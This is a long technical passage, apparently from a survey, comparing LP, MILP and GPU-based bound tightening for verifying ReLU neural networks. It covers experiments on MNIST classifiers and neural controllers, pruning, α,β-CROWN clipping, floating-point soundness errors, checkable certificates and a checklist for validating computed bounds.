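Badilla and colleagues studied the trade-off in 2023 on 96 fully connected MNIST networks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two kinds of regularisation (a penalty on large weights during training), three penalty strengths and four thresholds below which the researchers set weights to zero. For every neuron, they computed the naive bound from the first section, plus an LP bound and a MILP bound with a time limit of one hour each.

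The LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds. In the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, an LP bound was twice as large as the MILP bound. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. The LPs took much less time to solve. Setting more of the small weights to zero made the MILPs faster but had less effect on the LPs.

They then used the bounds as big-M constants in a verification problem, which searches the box around an image for the input that most favours a wrong label. They tested one network per architecture on ten images each, with $\epsilon = 0.18$ and a one-hour limit. The solver proved optimality most often with MILP bounds, followed by LP bounds and then naive bounds. When they instead counted the problems on which the solver came within 1% of optimality, LP bounds did better overall and beat MILP bounds on the network with two hidden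 layers of 800 neurons. MILP bounds were best on the deepest networks, and even the naive bounds worked well on the shallow ones.

Looser constants sometimes did better, which is odd because tighter ones can only improve the LP relaxation. Chance is a likely explanation, since a small change in the constants can alter the solver's search path, and ten problems per network are too few to average this out. The hour also excluded the time spent computing the bounds. This favours the MILP bounds, so LP bounds would look even better in a comparison of total time. The comparison with naive bounds exaggerates how much most users would gain from computing bounds with a solver, because interval arithmetic is as quick as the naive method and gives much tighter bounds.

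Badilla and colleagues recommend LP bounds as a rule of thumb. They also suggest combining methods, with naive bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers. RefineZono instead uses its MILPs in the early layers. The experiments do not compare the two orders. MILPs can improve bounds the most in the deepest layers, where LP bounds are loosest, but they are also most likely to time out there.

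### Controllers over several time steps

MILP bounds are more worthwhile when the same network appears several times in a row. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) studied small networks that imitate model predictive control, which chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over a forecast of the system. A network that imitates such a controller is faster and can run on simple hardware, but it loses the original controller's guarantees. To recover some of these guarantees, Sosnin and Tsay used MILPs to determine how far the network's action can be from the original controller's and which states the system can reach after four time steps.

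They trained 100 networks with six layers of 10 neurons and 100 with a single layer of 60, all for a system with four state variables. In the second question, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, so every time step adds another copy of the network to the program. Four steps with the six-layer controller amount to a network with 24 layers of ReLUs. A good controller steers the system back to its set point, so the exact range of states should shrink over time. In an example with a four-layer controller, the MILP bounds shrank, while the bounds from every other method grew exponentially.

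The table gives the reachability results for the six-layer controllers. "Four groups" is the partition-based formulation of Tsay and colleagues, with each neuron's inputs split into four groups. The gap is the distance between the optima of the final MILP and its LP relaxation.

| Bounds | Time for the bounds | Relaxation gap | Time for the final MILP | Solved within an hour, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
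| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 s | 2,217,424% | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 1.4 s | 463,992% | 933 s | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 65 s | 8,302% | 572 s | 82 |
| LP, big-M | 9.4 s | 5,016% | 423 s | 86 |
| LP, four groups | 85 s | 3,134% | 272 s | 96 |
| MILP | 1,126 s | 40% | 5.7 s | 100 |

The average times for the final MILP include only problems that every method solved. This leaves out the hardest problems, on which the MILP with looser bounds reached the time limit, so the averages understate the benefit of tight bounds.

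For a single solve, LP bounds with four groups have the lowest total time, about 357 seconds. MILP bounds take 1,132 seconds, slightly more than interval arithmetic. But each solve limits the reachable states in only one direction, and enclosing a set in four dimensions takes at least five directions. By the inequality above, MILP bounds have the lowest total for four or more directions (1,149 seconds against 1,171 for four). They may also make the further solves unnecessary, because exact bounds on the final state form the smallest box around the reachable set, which may be enough to prove the controller safe.

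On the controllers with one layer of 60 neurons, every method solved all 100 problems, so tighter bounds offered less benefit. The final solve took 63 seconds with interval arithmetic, 44 with LP bounds using the big-M encoding, and 8 with MILP bounds. Computing the LP bounds took under 4 seconds, while computing the MILP bounds took 431. The MILP bounds would need to be used for 19 directions before their total time fell below that of every version of the LP bounds.

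For the first question, about the largest difference from the original controller, the network appears only once, and even MILP bounds took no more than about 5 seconds to compute on average. On the six-layer networks, they cut the final solve time from 1,238 seconds to 885 and raised the number of solved problems from 67 to 73. Sosnin and Tsay think the gain was limited because most of the difficulty lies in encoding the original controller, which the neuron bounds do not affect. They still recommend computing the tightest bounds because they take so little time to compute.

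On the deep problems, α-CROWN took seven times as long as the LPs and gave a looser relaxation, although in theory its bounds converge to those of the big-M LP. Its usual advantage comes from running on a GPU, which hardly helps with networks this small.

### Changing the network instead

Someone building a network for use inside an optimisation problem can also choose one with better bounds. Several papers from 2026 take this approach.

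In *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues (2026) examined pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons from a trained network. In interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Setting a weight to zero removes a term from this sum, so no interval can become wider. In the toy network, $x_7 = x_5 - x_6 + 1$ has interval bounds of 0 and 3. Without the connection from $x_6$, it becomes $x_5 + 1$, with bounds of 1 and 3. Retraining the remaining weights could widen the intervals again, but in the paper's experiments the widths still fell steadily as pruning increased.

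The effect was largest in deep, narrow networks, where interval arithmetic gives the loosest bounds. With 20 hidden layers of 102 neurons, the average width of the bounds was about $10^{10}$ before pruning. One method trains the network so that whole neurons can be removed, and removing 60% of them reduced the average width by up to ten orders of magnitude. Across more than 1,000 networks with about 10,000 to 200,000 parameters, pruning made the optimisation between ten and ten thousand times as fast. Without pruning, the optimisation reached the two-hour limit for many of the networks with 50,000 parameters or more.

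Lastrucci and colleagues attribute this speed-up to fewer binary variables and smaller LPs as well as tighter bounds. The bounds were interval bounds with widths of $10^{10}$, so LPs might have tightened them a great deal without changing the weights. Pruning also requires extra training, which may take longer than the time it saves in a single optimisation, and it can reduce accuracy. On a model of a chemical plant, optimisation problems using sufficiently pruned versions of the larger networks were solved within seconds, mostly with prediction errors below 1%.

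Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, aim to reduce the number of linear pieces. They shift the biases of neurons that are almost always active or almost always inactive until those neurons become stable, and they merge neurons that switch on and off together. Bounds from interval arithmetic or LPs help select the neurons to change. On a design problem with three such networks, solving time fell by 40% to 50%, and solutions were within 1% of the reference. Plate and colleagues also cite a method by Tsay from the same year that penalises either large big-M constants or a large gap between the MILP and its LP relaxation during training.

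Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues (2026), in *DCEmbed*, do without bound tightening. They write the network as the difference of two convex functions, replace one of these with a linear approximation around the current solution, solve the resulting problem and repeat. This needs no binary variables for the ReLUs and no big-M constants. Their tests included two-stage stochastic programs, in which the user must make some decisions before uncertain quantities are known. On the largest of these, the method reached the best solution about five times as fast as Gurobi's own tool for embedding networks. Because it is a local search, it finds good solutions but gives no dual bound, so it is an alternative to bound tightening only when the user doesn't need a proof.

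None of these methods is suitable for verifying a network that someone else has trained and deployed. Pruning and merging change the function that the network computes. For example, at the input (1, 0), the toy network has $x_7 = 1$, but the pruned version has $x_7 = 2$. A proof about the pruned network therefore might not hold for the original.

### How α,β-CROWN searches

The main alternative to MILP bounds in robustness verification is α,β-CROWN. It first computes two linear functions of the network's input for every neuron, one that never exceeds the pre-activation and one that never falls below it. Minimising a linear function over a box takes a single pass over the inputs, so it needs no LP solver. The method bounds each unstable ReLU from above by the upper edge of the triangle and from below by a line $\alpha z$. Any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is sound, and the method uses gradient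 steps to search for the slopes that give the best bound. If it still can't prove that the margin over a rival label is positive, it splits on an unstable ReLU, as a MILP solver would. In each subproblem, it adds the condition that the neuron is active or inactive to the objective, with a multiplier $\beta$. Every non-negative $\beta$ gives a sound bound, so the method can also improve $\beta$ by gradient steps and stop at any time. These computations are simple arithmetic on large arrays, so a GPU can process many subproblems at once. For the MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, Liao and colleagues used the published settings, with batches of 1,024 subproblems.

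Every split shrinks the set of possible inputs, so all hidden-layer bounds could become tighter in each subproblem. α,β-CROWN has usually computed these bounds only once, at the start, and reused them throughout the search. This is sound because a bound for the whole box also holds for any part of it. *Clip-and-Verify*, by a team that works on α,β-CROWN, explains that updating all the hidden bounds in every subproblem takes far more time than the tighter relaxation saves. A verification question involves a few output neurons, but there can be thousands of hidden ones, and each needs its own optimisation. In one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a new round of propagation could take 10 seconds per subproblem. At that rate, 10,000 subproblems processed one after another would take more than a day.

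### Clipping, a cheaper way to update hidden bounds

The paper's alternative is to reuse the linear bounds that the verifier has already computed for the neuron it splits on. With these bounds, each split implies a linear inequality on the network's input. There are two ways to use this inequality.

The simpler one, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest box that still contains every point satisfying the inequality. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear functions over the smaller box. In the network just mentioned, this takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

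The other, complete clipping, applies the inequality to each neuron directly. Let $a \cdot x + c$ be the neuron's linear lower bound and $g \cdot x + h \leq 0$ the inequality from the split. The best lower bound these two allow is

$$\max_{\beta \geq 0} \; \min_{x \in \text{box}} \; \bigl( a \cdot x + c + \beta\,(g \cdot x + h) \bigr).$$

The added term is never positive where the inequality holds, so the inner minimum is a sound bound for every $\beta$. For a fixed $\beta$, setting each input to whichever end of its interval makes the expression smaller gives the minimum. That choice can change only at $\beta = -a_j/g_j$, so the program only has to check these breakpoints and $\beta = 0$.

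Take the neuron from the section on encoding with pre-activation $v_1 + v_2 - 1.5$ and inputs between 0 and 1. In the branch where it is active, $v_1 + v_2 \geq 1.5$. Suppose another neuron in the same layer has pre-activation $v_1 + 2v_2 - 1$, which ranges from −1 to 2 over the full box. Relaxed clipping raises the lower limit of both inputs to 0.5, because neither can exceed 1. The second neuron's lower bound becomes 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. For complete clipping, the expression to maximise is

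$$\min(0,\,1-\beta) + \min(0,\,2-\beta) + 1.5\,\beta - 1.$$

It equals −1 at $\beta = 0$, 0.5 at $\beta = 1$ and 1 at $\beta = 2$, then falls. The lower bound is therefore 1, which the input (1, 0.5) attains. Either method shows that the second neuron is always active in this branch, so the search never has to split on it there.

When several splits produce several inequalities, complete clipping adjusts their multipliers one at a time. In a test against Gurobi, which was limited to ten steps of its LP algorithm, a round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds and Gurobi's took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy. When there are many unstable neurons, the verifier ranks them with the BaB-SR rule from the previous section and applies complete clipping only to those with the highest scores.

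On three competition benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region instead of the ReLUs, clipping removed a large part of the search.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 million | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Controllers (lsnc) | 142 million | 92 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
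| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, but it was faster than relaxed clipping on only one of the three benchmarks. On nn4sys it took more than twice as long, even though it needed a fifth fewer subproblems. So even with clipping, computing the tightest bounds can take more time than it saves. But for one control problem with a large set of starting states, complete clipping finished in 29 hours, while relaxed clipping and the search without clipping both ran out of time after three days.

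The gains on image classifiers, where the verifier splits on ReLUs, were smaller. Clipping raised the share of verified images from 59.5% to 63% on CIFAR-100 networks and from 67.5% to 70% on TinyImageNet networks. On CNN-B-Adv, the CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs from the previous section, the share rose from 47% to 49%. When the verifier also used BICCOS, a method that adds cutting planes to the search, clipping raised the share only from 51% to 51.5%.

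### MILP bounds against the GPU search

Liao and colleagues instead spend most of the time on hidden bounds. Their verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 seconds on the larger networks. If an image is still undecided, it computes partial MILP bounds layer by layer up to the output. They compared it with α,β-CROWN alone and with refined β-CROWN, which computes full MILP bounds for as many early neurons as time allows and then starts the GPU search from those bounds. The table gives the percentage of images that each verifier left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets.

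| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 30 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 55 (19 s) | 50 (1,026 s) | 13 (92 s) | 13 (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 47 (17 s) | 46 (930 s) | 9 (80 s) | 8 (71 s) |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 58 (20 s) | 58 (1,163 s) | 21 (102 s) | 15 (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 55 (18 s) | 54 (1,083 s) | 16 (83 s) | 8 (78 s) |
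| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 51 (16 s) | 50 (1,002 s) | – | 10 (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 22 (9 s) | 20 (373 s) | – | 11 (417 s) |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 0 (2 s) | 0 (2 s) | – | 0 (2 s) |

Giving α,β-CROWN more time hardly helped on the first six networks. Both methods that use MILP bounds decided far more images, and on the MNIST networks they were also much faster than the long GPU runs. On the shallow networks, full MILP bounds were as good as partial ones, because refined β-CROWN could compute them for almost every neuron. On networks with eight hidden layers, it could compute them for only a fraction of the neurons, and it left twice as many images undecided on 8×200 as Hybrid MILP did.

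Bounding the hidden neurons first verified more images than solving a single MILP for the whole question. On 5×100, with a limit of 10,000 seconds, a full MILP encoding verified 40% of the images, the same share as α,β-CROWN's long run, while Hybrid MILP verified 77%. But computing MILP bounds can reduce the number of images verified if it takes too much of the available time. In earlier results on CNN-B-Adv that Liao and colleagues quote, refined β-CROWN verified 27% of the images in an average of 361 seconds, while plain β-CROWN verified 46.5% in 32 seconds.

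Hybrid MILP takes much longer than its average time on difficult images. On CNN-B-Adv, 22% of the images reached the MILP stage, and the MILPs settled about half of them. If the average of 417 seconds covers all the images, each image that reached this stage took roughly half an hour.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Each percentage comes from the first 100 images of a data set, so the difference between 9% and 8% on 5×200 is one image, too few to support a conclusion. The drop from 50% to 13% on 5×100 is far too large to be chance. The verifiers ran on the same images, which makes the comparison more reliable than if each had run on a separate sample.

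Liao and colleagues, who developed Hybrid MILP, set its initial time limit and number of open neurons according to the network. They chose the numbers for the four smaller MNIST networks so that the running time would be similar to refined β-CROWN's. For α,β-CROWN, they reused the published settings and changed only the time limit. An expert might improve α,β-CROWN's results by tuning it for a 2,000-second run, though probably not enough to close a gap of 37 points.

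The running times depend on different hardware. Partial MILP used 20 CPU threads, while α,β-CROWN used more than 4,096 GPU threads. More CPU cores would speed up Hybrid MILP, and a faster GPU would speed up α,β-CROWN. The times are therefore a fair guide to performance on one particular workstation, but not to how much computation the methods need in general.

The baseline has also improved since. On CNN-B-Adv, the best version of α,β-CROWN in *Clip-and-Verify* proves 51.5% of the images robust, and an attack shows that at most 65% are, which leaves 13.5% undecided. This is not far from Hybrid MILP's 11%, and the verifier took an average of under 8 seconds per verified image. The two papers used different images, so these figures cannot rank the methods, but they suggest that the advantage of MILP bounds on this network is now smaller than the table shows. *Clip-and-Verify* does not report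 results for the MNIST networks in the table, where the advantage was largest.

### Easy and hard instances

The two groups' claims about whether hidden-layer bounds deserve much computation apply to different procedures, so they don't necessarily conflict. *Clip-and-Verify* objects to updating all the hidden bounds in every subproblem, which multiplies the computation by the number of subproblems. Refined β-CROWN and Hybrid MILP compute their bounds once per image, and refined β-CROWN then reuses them in every subproblem without recomputing them.

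Whether the one-off computation of tighter bounds is worthwhile depends on how long the search would otherwise take. Suppose a proof requires splitting on $k$ neurons in every branch. The search then has $2^k$ leaves and takes time proportional to that number. Raising the time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds allows 200 times as many leaves, which is enough for fewer than eight more splits per branch. This fits the result on 5×100, where the longer limit increased the share of verified images only from 33% to 40%. Tighter bounds that make eight of the $k$ neurons stable achieve as much as the 200-fold increase in time. Real searches prune many branches early, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide.

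An easy instance has no long search for tighter bounds to shorten. α,β-CROWN decided the ResNet images in about 2 seconds each, which would be too little time to solve even one LP for each of the network's 107,496 ReLUs. The training that made this network easy to verify left it with an accuracy of only 29%. The first six networks in the table had no such training. Liao and colleagues chose them because they were hard for α,β-CROWN, so the results on these networks do not show how often a user will meet a hard instance.

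Hybrid MILP sensibly starts with the GPU search, stops it after 10 to 30 seconds, and computes MILP bounds only for the images left undecided. This is why it does no worse on the ResNet than the GPU search alone. Hybrid MILP then bounds the output with another partial MILP instead of returning to the GPU, so the experiments do not show how well α,β-CROWN would search if it started from the same bounds on the hidden neurons.

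### Competition results and network sizes

Results from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, seem to favour the GPU search. α,β-CROWN won the four competitions up to 2024, according to Liao and colleagues, and the 2025 competition, according to *Clip-and-Verify*. It won again in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, though it also used MILPs in a supporting role on smaller networks.

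However, the competition is weak evidence about hard instances. Liao and colleagues note that its benchmarks have mostly been problems a verifier can solve within tens of seconds, with a typical limit of 300 seconds. If a method needs half an hour of processor time for a difficult image, its strengths won't show under these rules, and developers who want to win have little reason to include it.

How large a network each approach can handle depends on how many binary variables it keeps. Liao and colleagues put the limit for full MILP bounds, as refined β-CROWN computes them, at about 2,000 ReLUs. Partial MILP has handled CNN-B-Adv, which has about 2 million parameters. The GPU search can process the ResNet with 107,496 ReLUs, and the benchmarks in *Clip-and-Verify* include vision transformers, which are image networks that do not rely on convolutions. With clipping, the verifier proved 61%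 of the properties in the vision transformer benchmark. Exact optimisation over a network remains limited to much smaller models. In experiments by Lastrucci and colleagues, Gurobi solved networks with 200,000 parameters within two hours only after pruning had removed at least 60% of their neurons or nearly all of their weights.

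## Numerical errors and checks on the computed bounds

The proof that a dual bound is sound assumes exact arithmetic. Solvers instead compute with floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits in the usual double precision, and they accept solutions that violate a constraint by less than a set tolerance. In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, a paper on a new version of the open-source solver SCIP, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) point out that virtually all MILP solvers work this way and so cannot guarantee that rounding has not affected their results. Some of these errors only loosen a neuron bound, but others can make it false.

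### Tolerances that loosen a bound

A solver treats a binary variable as whole if it lies close enough to 0 or 1, for instance within 0.00001. Suppose a neuron has the loose bounds −10,000 and 10,000, and its pre-activation on some input is −5. Its true output is 0, and the big-M constraint $a \leq u\,\delta$ should enforce this when $\delta = 0$. If the solver accepts $\delta = 0.00001$ instead, the constraint becomes

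$$a \leq 10{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 0.1,$$

so the inactive neuron can output 0.1. Splitting on $\delta$ would remove the error, but the solver has no reason to split on a variable that it already regards as whole.

The error cannot make the neuron bound false. The LP relaxation allows every fractional $\delta$, so it already contains this point, and the dual bound accounts for it. Accepting the point only enlarges the feasible set, which can lower a minimum or raise a maximum. The same is true when the solver lets a solution violate an inequality slightly. However, the incumbent may no longer correspond to a real run of the network, so an apparent adversarial example can turn out not to be one when someone runs the network on it.

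### Errors that can make a bound false

To bound an LP, a solver multiplies its constraints by non-negative numbers, called multipliers, and adds them up. In the toy network, the LP's lower bound on $x_7 = x_1 + x_2 - x_6 + 1$ uses three constraints. They are $x_6 \leq (x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ with multiplier 1, $x_1 \geq 0$ with 0.5 and $x_2 \geq 0$ with 1.5. Together they give

$$x_7 \;\geq\; 0.5\,x_1 + 1.5\,x_2 + 0.5 \;\geq\; 0.5.$$

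Suppose rounding changes the last multiplier to 1.50001. The terms in $x_2$ then no longer cancel, and the sum proves only that $x_7 \geq 0.5 - 0.00001\,x_2$. Since $x_2$ is at most 1, the proven bound is 0.49999. A solver that ignores the leftover term would still report 0.5. That value happens to be correct here, but for another neuron the reported value could be above the true minimum. If $x_2$ could reach 10,000, the same leftover term would lower the proven bound by 0.1.

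A solver can also wrongly declare a branch infeasible. In the small network from Marzari and colleagues, the final value has a minimum of −33, which lies in the branch where the neuron with output $r$ is active. If the solver discarded that branch before finding any incumbent, it would report the other branch's minimum of 0 as the lower bound, which is 33 too high. A tiny rounding error can therefore make the bound wrong by any amount. A good incumbent limits this error, because the solver never reports a lower bound above the incumbent's value.

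Even a perfect solver leaves one source of error, because the MILP models the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after every operation, often to about seven digits. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) in floating-point arithmetic. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check the outputs of deployed networks, notes that results can also vary with how the software merges and schedules operations. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input.

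Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports that rounding errors, both in verifiers and in the networks they verify, have produced false robustness certificates. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and most other verifiers assume that both the verifier and the network use real arithmetic. DeepZ and DeepPoly, as implemented in the ERAN toolbox, account for rounding. But Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, point out that tools of this kind often pass hard questions to a MILP solver and may then lose their soundness guarantee. This concern applies to RefineZono, which replaces some of DeepZ's bounds with bounds from a floating-point solver.

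### Tighter constants and safety margins

The simplest remedy is to use tighter bounds as big-M constants. With $u = 1$ instead of 10,000, the tolerance in the example above lets the inactive neuron output only 0.00001. Tjeng and colleagues say that their tight encoding and bound tightening dramatically improve the MILP's numerical conditioning, so rounding errors affect the result less. But their comparisons measure running time rather than accuracy. Tighter constants also take time to compute, and they make errors smaller and rarer but don't rule them out.

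Another common precaution is a safety margin, for example subtracting 0.0001 from every lower bound and adding it to every upper bound. The drawbacks are small: some neurons that were barely stable become unstable and need a binary variable again, and the other bounds become slightly looser. But the margin doesn't prove that the bounds are valid, because nobody has shown that the error is smaller than 0.0001. It would not cover the leftover term worth 0.1, let alone the error from the lost branch.

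A margin can be part of a proof if it comes from a proven limit on the error. Murray derives such a limit for the rounding error in a deployed network. The method certifies robustness using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the network's output can change as the input changes, rather than neuron bounds. It increases the lead required of the correct label by enough to cover rounding error anywhere in the input region.

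The number of certificates lost by allowing for rounding depended heavily on the network. With 32-bit arithmetic, the share of MNIST test images that were both correctly classified and certified fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%. On a CIFAR-10 network it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, or to 27.5% when the method also used measurements from a more precise run of the network. Murray also tested ERAN's GPU version of DeepPoly, modified to make a deliberately lenient allowance for 32-bit rounding. With this method, the share on the same CIFAR-10 network fell from 41.3% to 3.0%. With 64-bit arithmetic, neither method lost any certificates. Deploying the network in double precision, where the hardware allows it, is therefore an effective way to reduce the number of certificates lost to a rigorous allowance for rounding.

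Some researchers encode the deployed arithmetic itself:

- FMIPVerify uses a MILP that allows for the network's rounding. According to Murray, its developers tested it on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.
- Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, consider networks for processors that support only integer arithmetic. Their MILP reproduces the network's calculations bit by bit.
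- *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies general program verifiers to the network's code. In the simplest setting, one of them, ESBMC, answered 162 of 912 problems, all correctly, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another, PeSCo, wrongly declared 10 properties true.

These methods make the question match the deployed network, but a MILP solver can still make numerical errors in answering it.

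### Safe dual bounds and exact solvers

Directed rounding rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so interval arithmetic that uses it gives bounds that contain the exact result. Directed rounding can also correct a dual bound. One takes the solver's approximate multipliers, computes the leftover terms with directed rounding, and assumes the worst value for each variable. For $x_7$ with the multiplier 1.50001, this gives a safe bound of 0.49999 instead of 0.5. The correction takes little time because it does not solve the LP again.

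SCIP 10.0 has a new mode that solves MILPs exactly, which includes a correction of this kind called bound shift. Bound shift can fail if a variable has no finite bounds, and when it fails, SCIP solves the LP in exact fractions. This cause of failure is avoidable in a network's MILP because every variable can have finite bounds. The exact mode also simplifies the problem in exact fractions before the search. To repair an approximate solution, it fixes the integer variables at whole numbers and solves the remaining LP exactly, which would remove an error like the spurious output of 0.1.

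Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with ordinary SCIP on a standard collection of MILPs, running each problem three times with a two-hour limit. The table covers the 350 runs that at least one version completed.

| Version of SCIP | Runs solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 2,731 s |
| Floating-point, with only the features available in exact mode | 235 | 1,059 s |
| Floating-point, default | 342 | 255 s |

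The exact mode was about ten times slower than the default but less than three times slower than the version with the same features. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from missing features that do not yet have an exact version, and future releases may reduce it. The collection contains general MILPs rather than neural network problems, and the slowdown varies widely between problems.

When an exact solver computes neuron bounds, the weights must enter the program exactly, because rounding them to six digits in a file changes the network. The constants for earlier layers must also be valid bounds, or the solver will find the exact optimum of the wrong program. A proof takes less computation if all the constants are computed with interval arithmetic and directed rounding, and the exact solver is used only for the final problem. Constants that are valid but loose do not change a MILP's optimum,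 so this still gives the right answer if the solver can finish.

Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, does not use MILP, so it needs no binary variables for ReLUs. It computes an interval for every neuron with directed rounding, working both forwards from the input and backwards from the condition that a counterexample must meet. If the intervals do not settle whether a counterexample exists, JET halves the input region along its widest side and repeats the process on each part. It also runs the network on the midpoint of each part to look for a counterexample.

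Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine problems from a competition benchmark, all with a single hidden layer. JET found counterexamples to two and timed out on the other seven after five minutes. Tsao and Talbot conclude from the lack of wrong answers that JET is sound. This is weak evidence, since JET never returned a proof of safety that could have been wrong. The case for its soundness rests on its design, and its usefulness for proving robustness has not been demonstrated.

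Their results for existing verifiers are more informative. With the built-in attacks switched off, α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each reported proofs for two problems that have counterexamples. Tsao and Talbot attribute such errors to floating-point arithmetic, but the experiment does not distinguish rounding errors from programming mistakes. α,β-CROWN had made no errors on this benchmark with its competition settings. PyRAT's CPU version, which uses directed rounding, also made no errors but solved only one of the nine problems within the time limit.

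Tsao and Talbot also give an example in which Gurobi's solution lies just outside intervals that contain an exact solution, with a discrepancy around the fourteenth decimal place. The problem consists of trigonometric equations and is not a MILP. The example confirms that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, but it is not evidence of a false dual bound.

### Certificates that another program can check

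A certificate is a record of the steps that prove a bound. For the MILP bound $x_7 \geq 1$ in the toy network, it needs one calculation per branch:

- If $\delta = 0$, the encoding gives $x_6 \leq 0$. Adding $x_1 \geq 0$ and $x_2 \geq 0$ gives $x_7 = x_1 + x_2 - x_6 + 1 \geq 1$.
- If $\delta = 1$, the encoding gives $x_6 \leq x_1 - x_2$. Adding $x_2 \geq 0$ twice gives $x_7 \geq 2x_2 + 1 \geq 1$.

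Since $\delta$ must be 0 or 1, the bound holds for every input. *A proof system for certifying symmetry and optimality reasoning in integer programming* (2023) describes the general form of this last step. Each subproblem has a dual bound that is valid only under that subproblem's assumptions, and the proof combines these bounds into one that holds without those assumptions.

A checking program only has to multiply and add fractions, so it can be far simpler than the solver that found the proof. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) explains that a certificate lists every bound the solver derived and why it holds. SCIP can write such certificates in the VIPR format, and one of the available checkers has been formally proved correct. According to Hojny and colleagues, writing and checking a certificate take no longer than solving the problem.

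The certificate covers SCIP's search but generally not the simplifications SCIP makes beforehand. The certificate also cannot show that the MILP describes the right network. If someone enters a weight with the wrong sign, SCIP can produce a valid certificate for a false neuron bound.

Gokavarapu adapts certificates to ReLU networks. A bound's certificate consists of non-negative fractions that multiply the constraints, and the checker confirms that the weighted sum is exactly the claimed inequality. For example, suppose a neuron has pre-activation $s = -2x - 1/5$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Adding twice the inequality $-x \leq 0$ to $s + 2x \leq -1/5$ gives $s \leq -1/5$, which proves that the neuron is inactive.

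An infeasible branch has a similar certificate, in which the constraints add up to a contradiction. For example, adding $z_1 \leq 1/8$, $z_2 \leq 1/8$ and $z_1 + z_2 \geq 1/3$ gives $0 \leq -1/12$. If a solver wrongly declares a branch infeasible, no valid certificate exists, so the checker would catch the error.

Gokavarapu proves that the checks are sound and that every bound an LP can establish has a certificate, provided the LP's data are rational numbers and it has a finite optimum. The certificate for an infeasible branch never needs more constraints than the number of variables plus one, but a search with a million leaves still needs a million certificates. The paper demonstrates the method on small examples worked by hand. It only proposes a verifier that would produce these certificates for trained networks, and gives no running times or file sizes.

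### A checklist for computed bounds

The tests below can expose false neuron bounds without an exact solver, but bounds that pass every test may still be false. Each comparison should allow for a small rounding difference, such as 0.00001.

1. Run the network on many inputs from the region. Every pre-activation must stay inside its bounds. Include corners of the box and inputs from attacks, since random inputs rarely come close to the extremes. A clear violation proves that a bound is false. If it occurs in the first layer, the MILP probably uses different weights, pixel scaling or input limits from the network. If it first occurs in a later layer, look for the cause there or in the bounds of the layers before it.

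2. Compare the new bounds with the old ones. The final interval must lie inside the old interval. If it does not, the program has probably overwritten the old bounds instead of intersecting the two. Compare the solver's raw results too. A looser result is normal after a timeout or from a relaxation. If a full MILP ran to optimality and still gave a clearly wider interval, either the old bound is false or the MILP admits behaviour that the network does not have.

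3. Test the code on a tiny network and compare the results with an enumeration of its ReLU patterns. A mismatch usually indicates a programming error, such as a missing bias or exchanged bounds, because small numbers leave little room for rounding errors.

4. Run the network on the input from each incumbent. It must reproduce the value that the solver reported. If it does not, find the first neuron whose value differs. A small difference at a neuron with large constants suggests a tolerance problem, while a large one suggests an encoding error. In a partial MILP or a window, a mismatch is normal because the program contains points that are not real runs.

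5. Check the log. For every solve, it should contain the solver's status, the dual bound and the incumbent's value, and the stored bound must come from the dual bound. If the program stored the incumbent's value instead, every bound from a solve that stopped early is suspect. If the log has only one unlabelled number per solve, nobody can tell which it is, and the solves need repeating.

The enumeration computes the range of the network's linear function on each activation pattern's part of the input region. The union of these ranges is the exact range. The table shows this calculation for the toy network's final value $x_{11}$.

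| $x_4$ | $x_8$ | Part of the input square | $x_{11}$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | $x_1 \leq x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$ | $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 3.25$ | [3.25, 5.25] |
| Inactive | Active | $x_1 \leq x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1$ | $3x_1 + 3x_2 + 2.25$ | [5.25, 8.25] |
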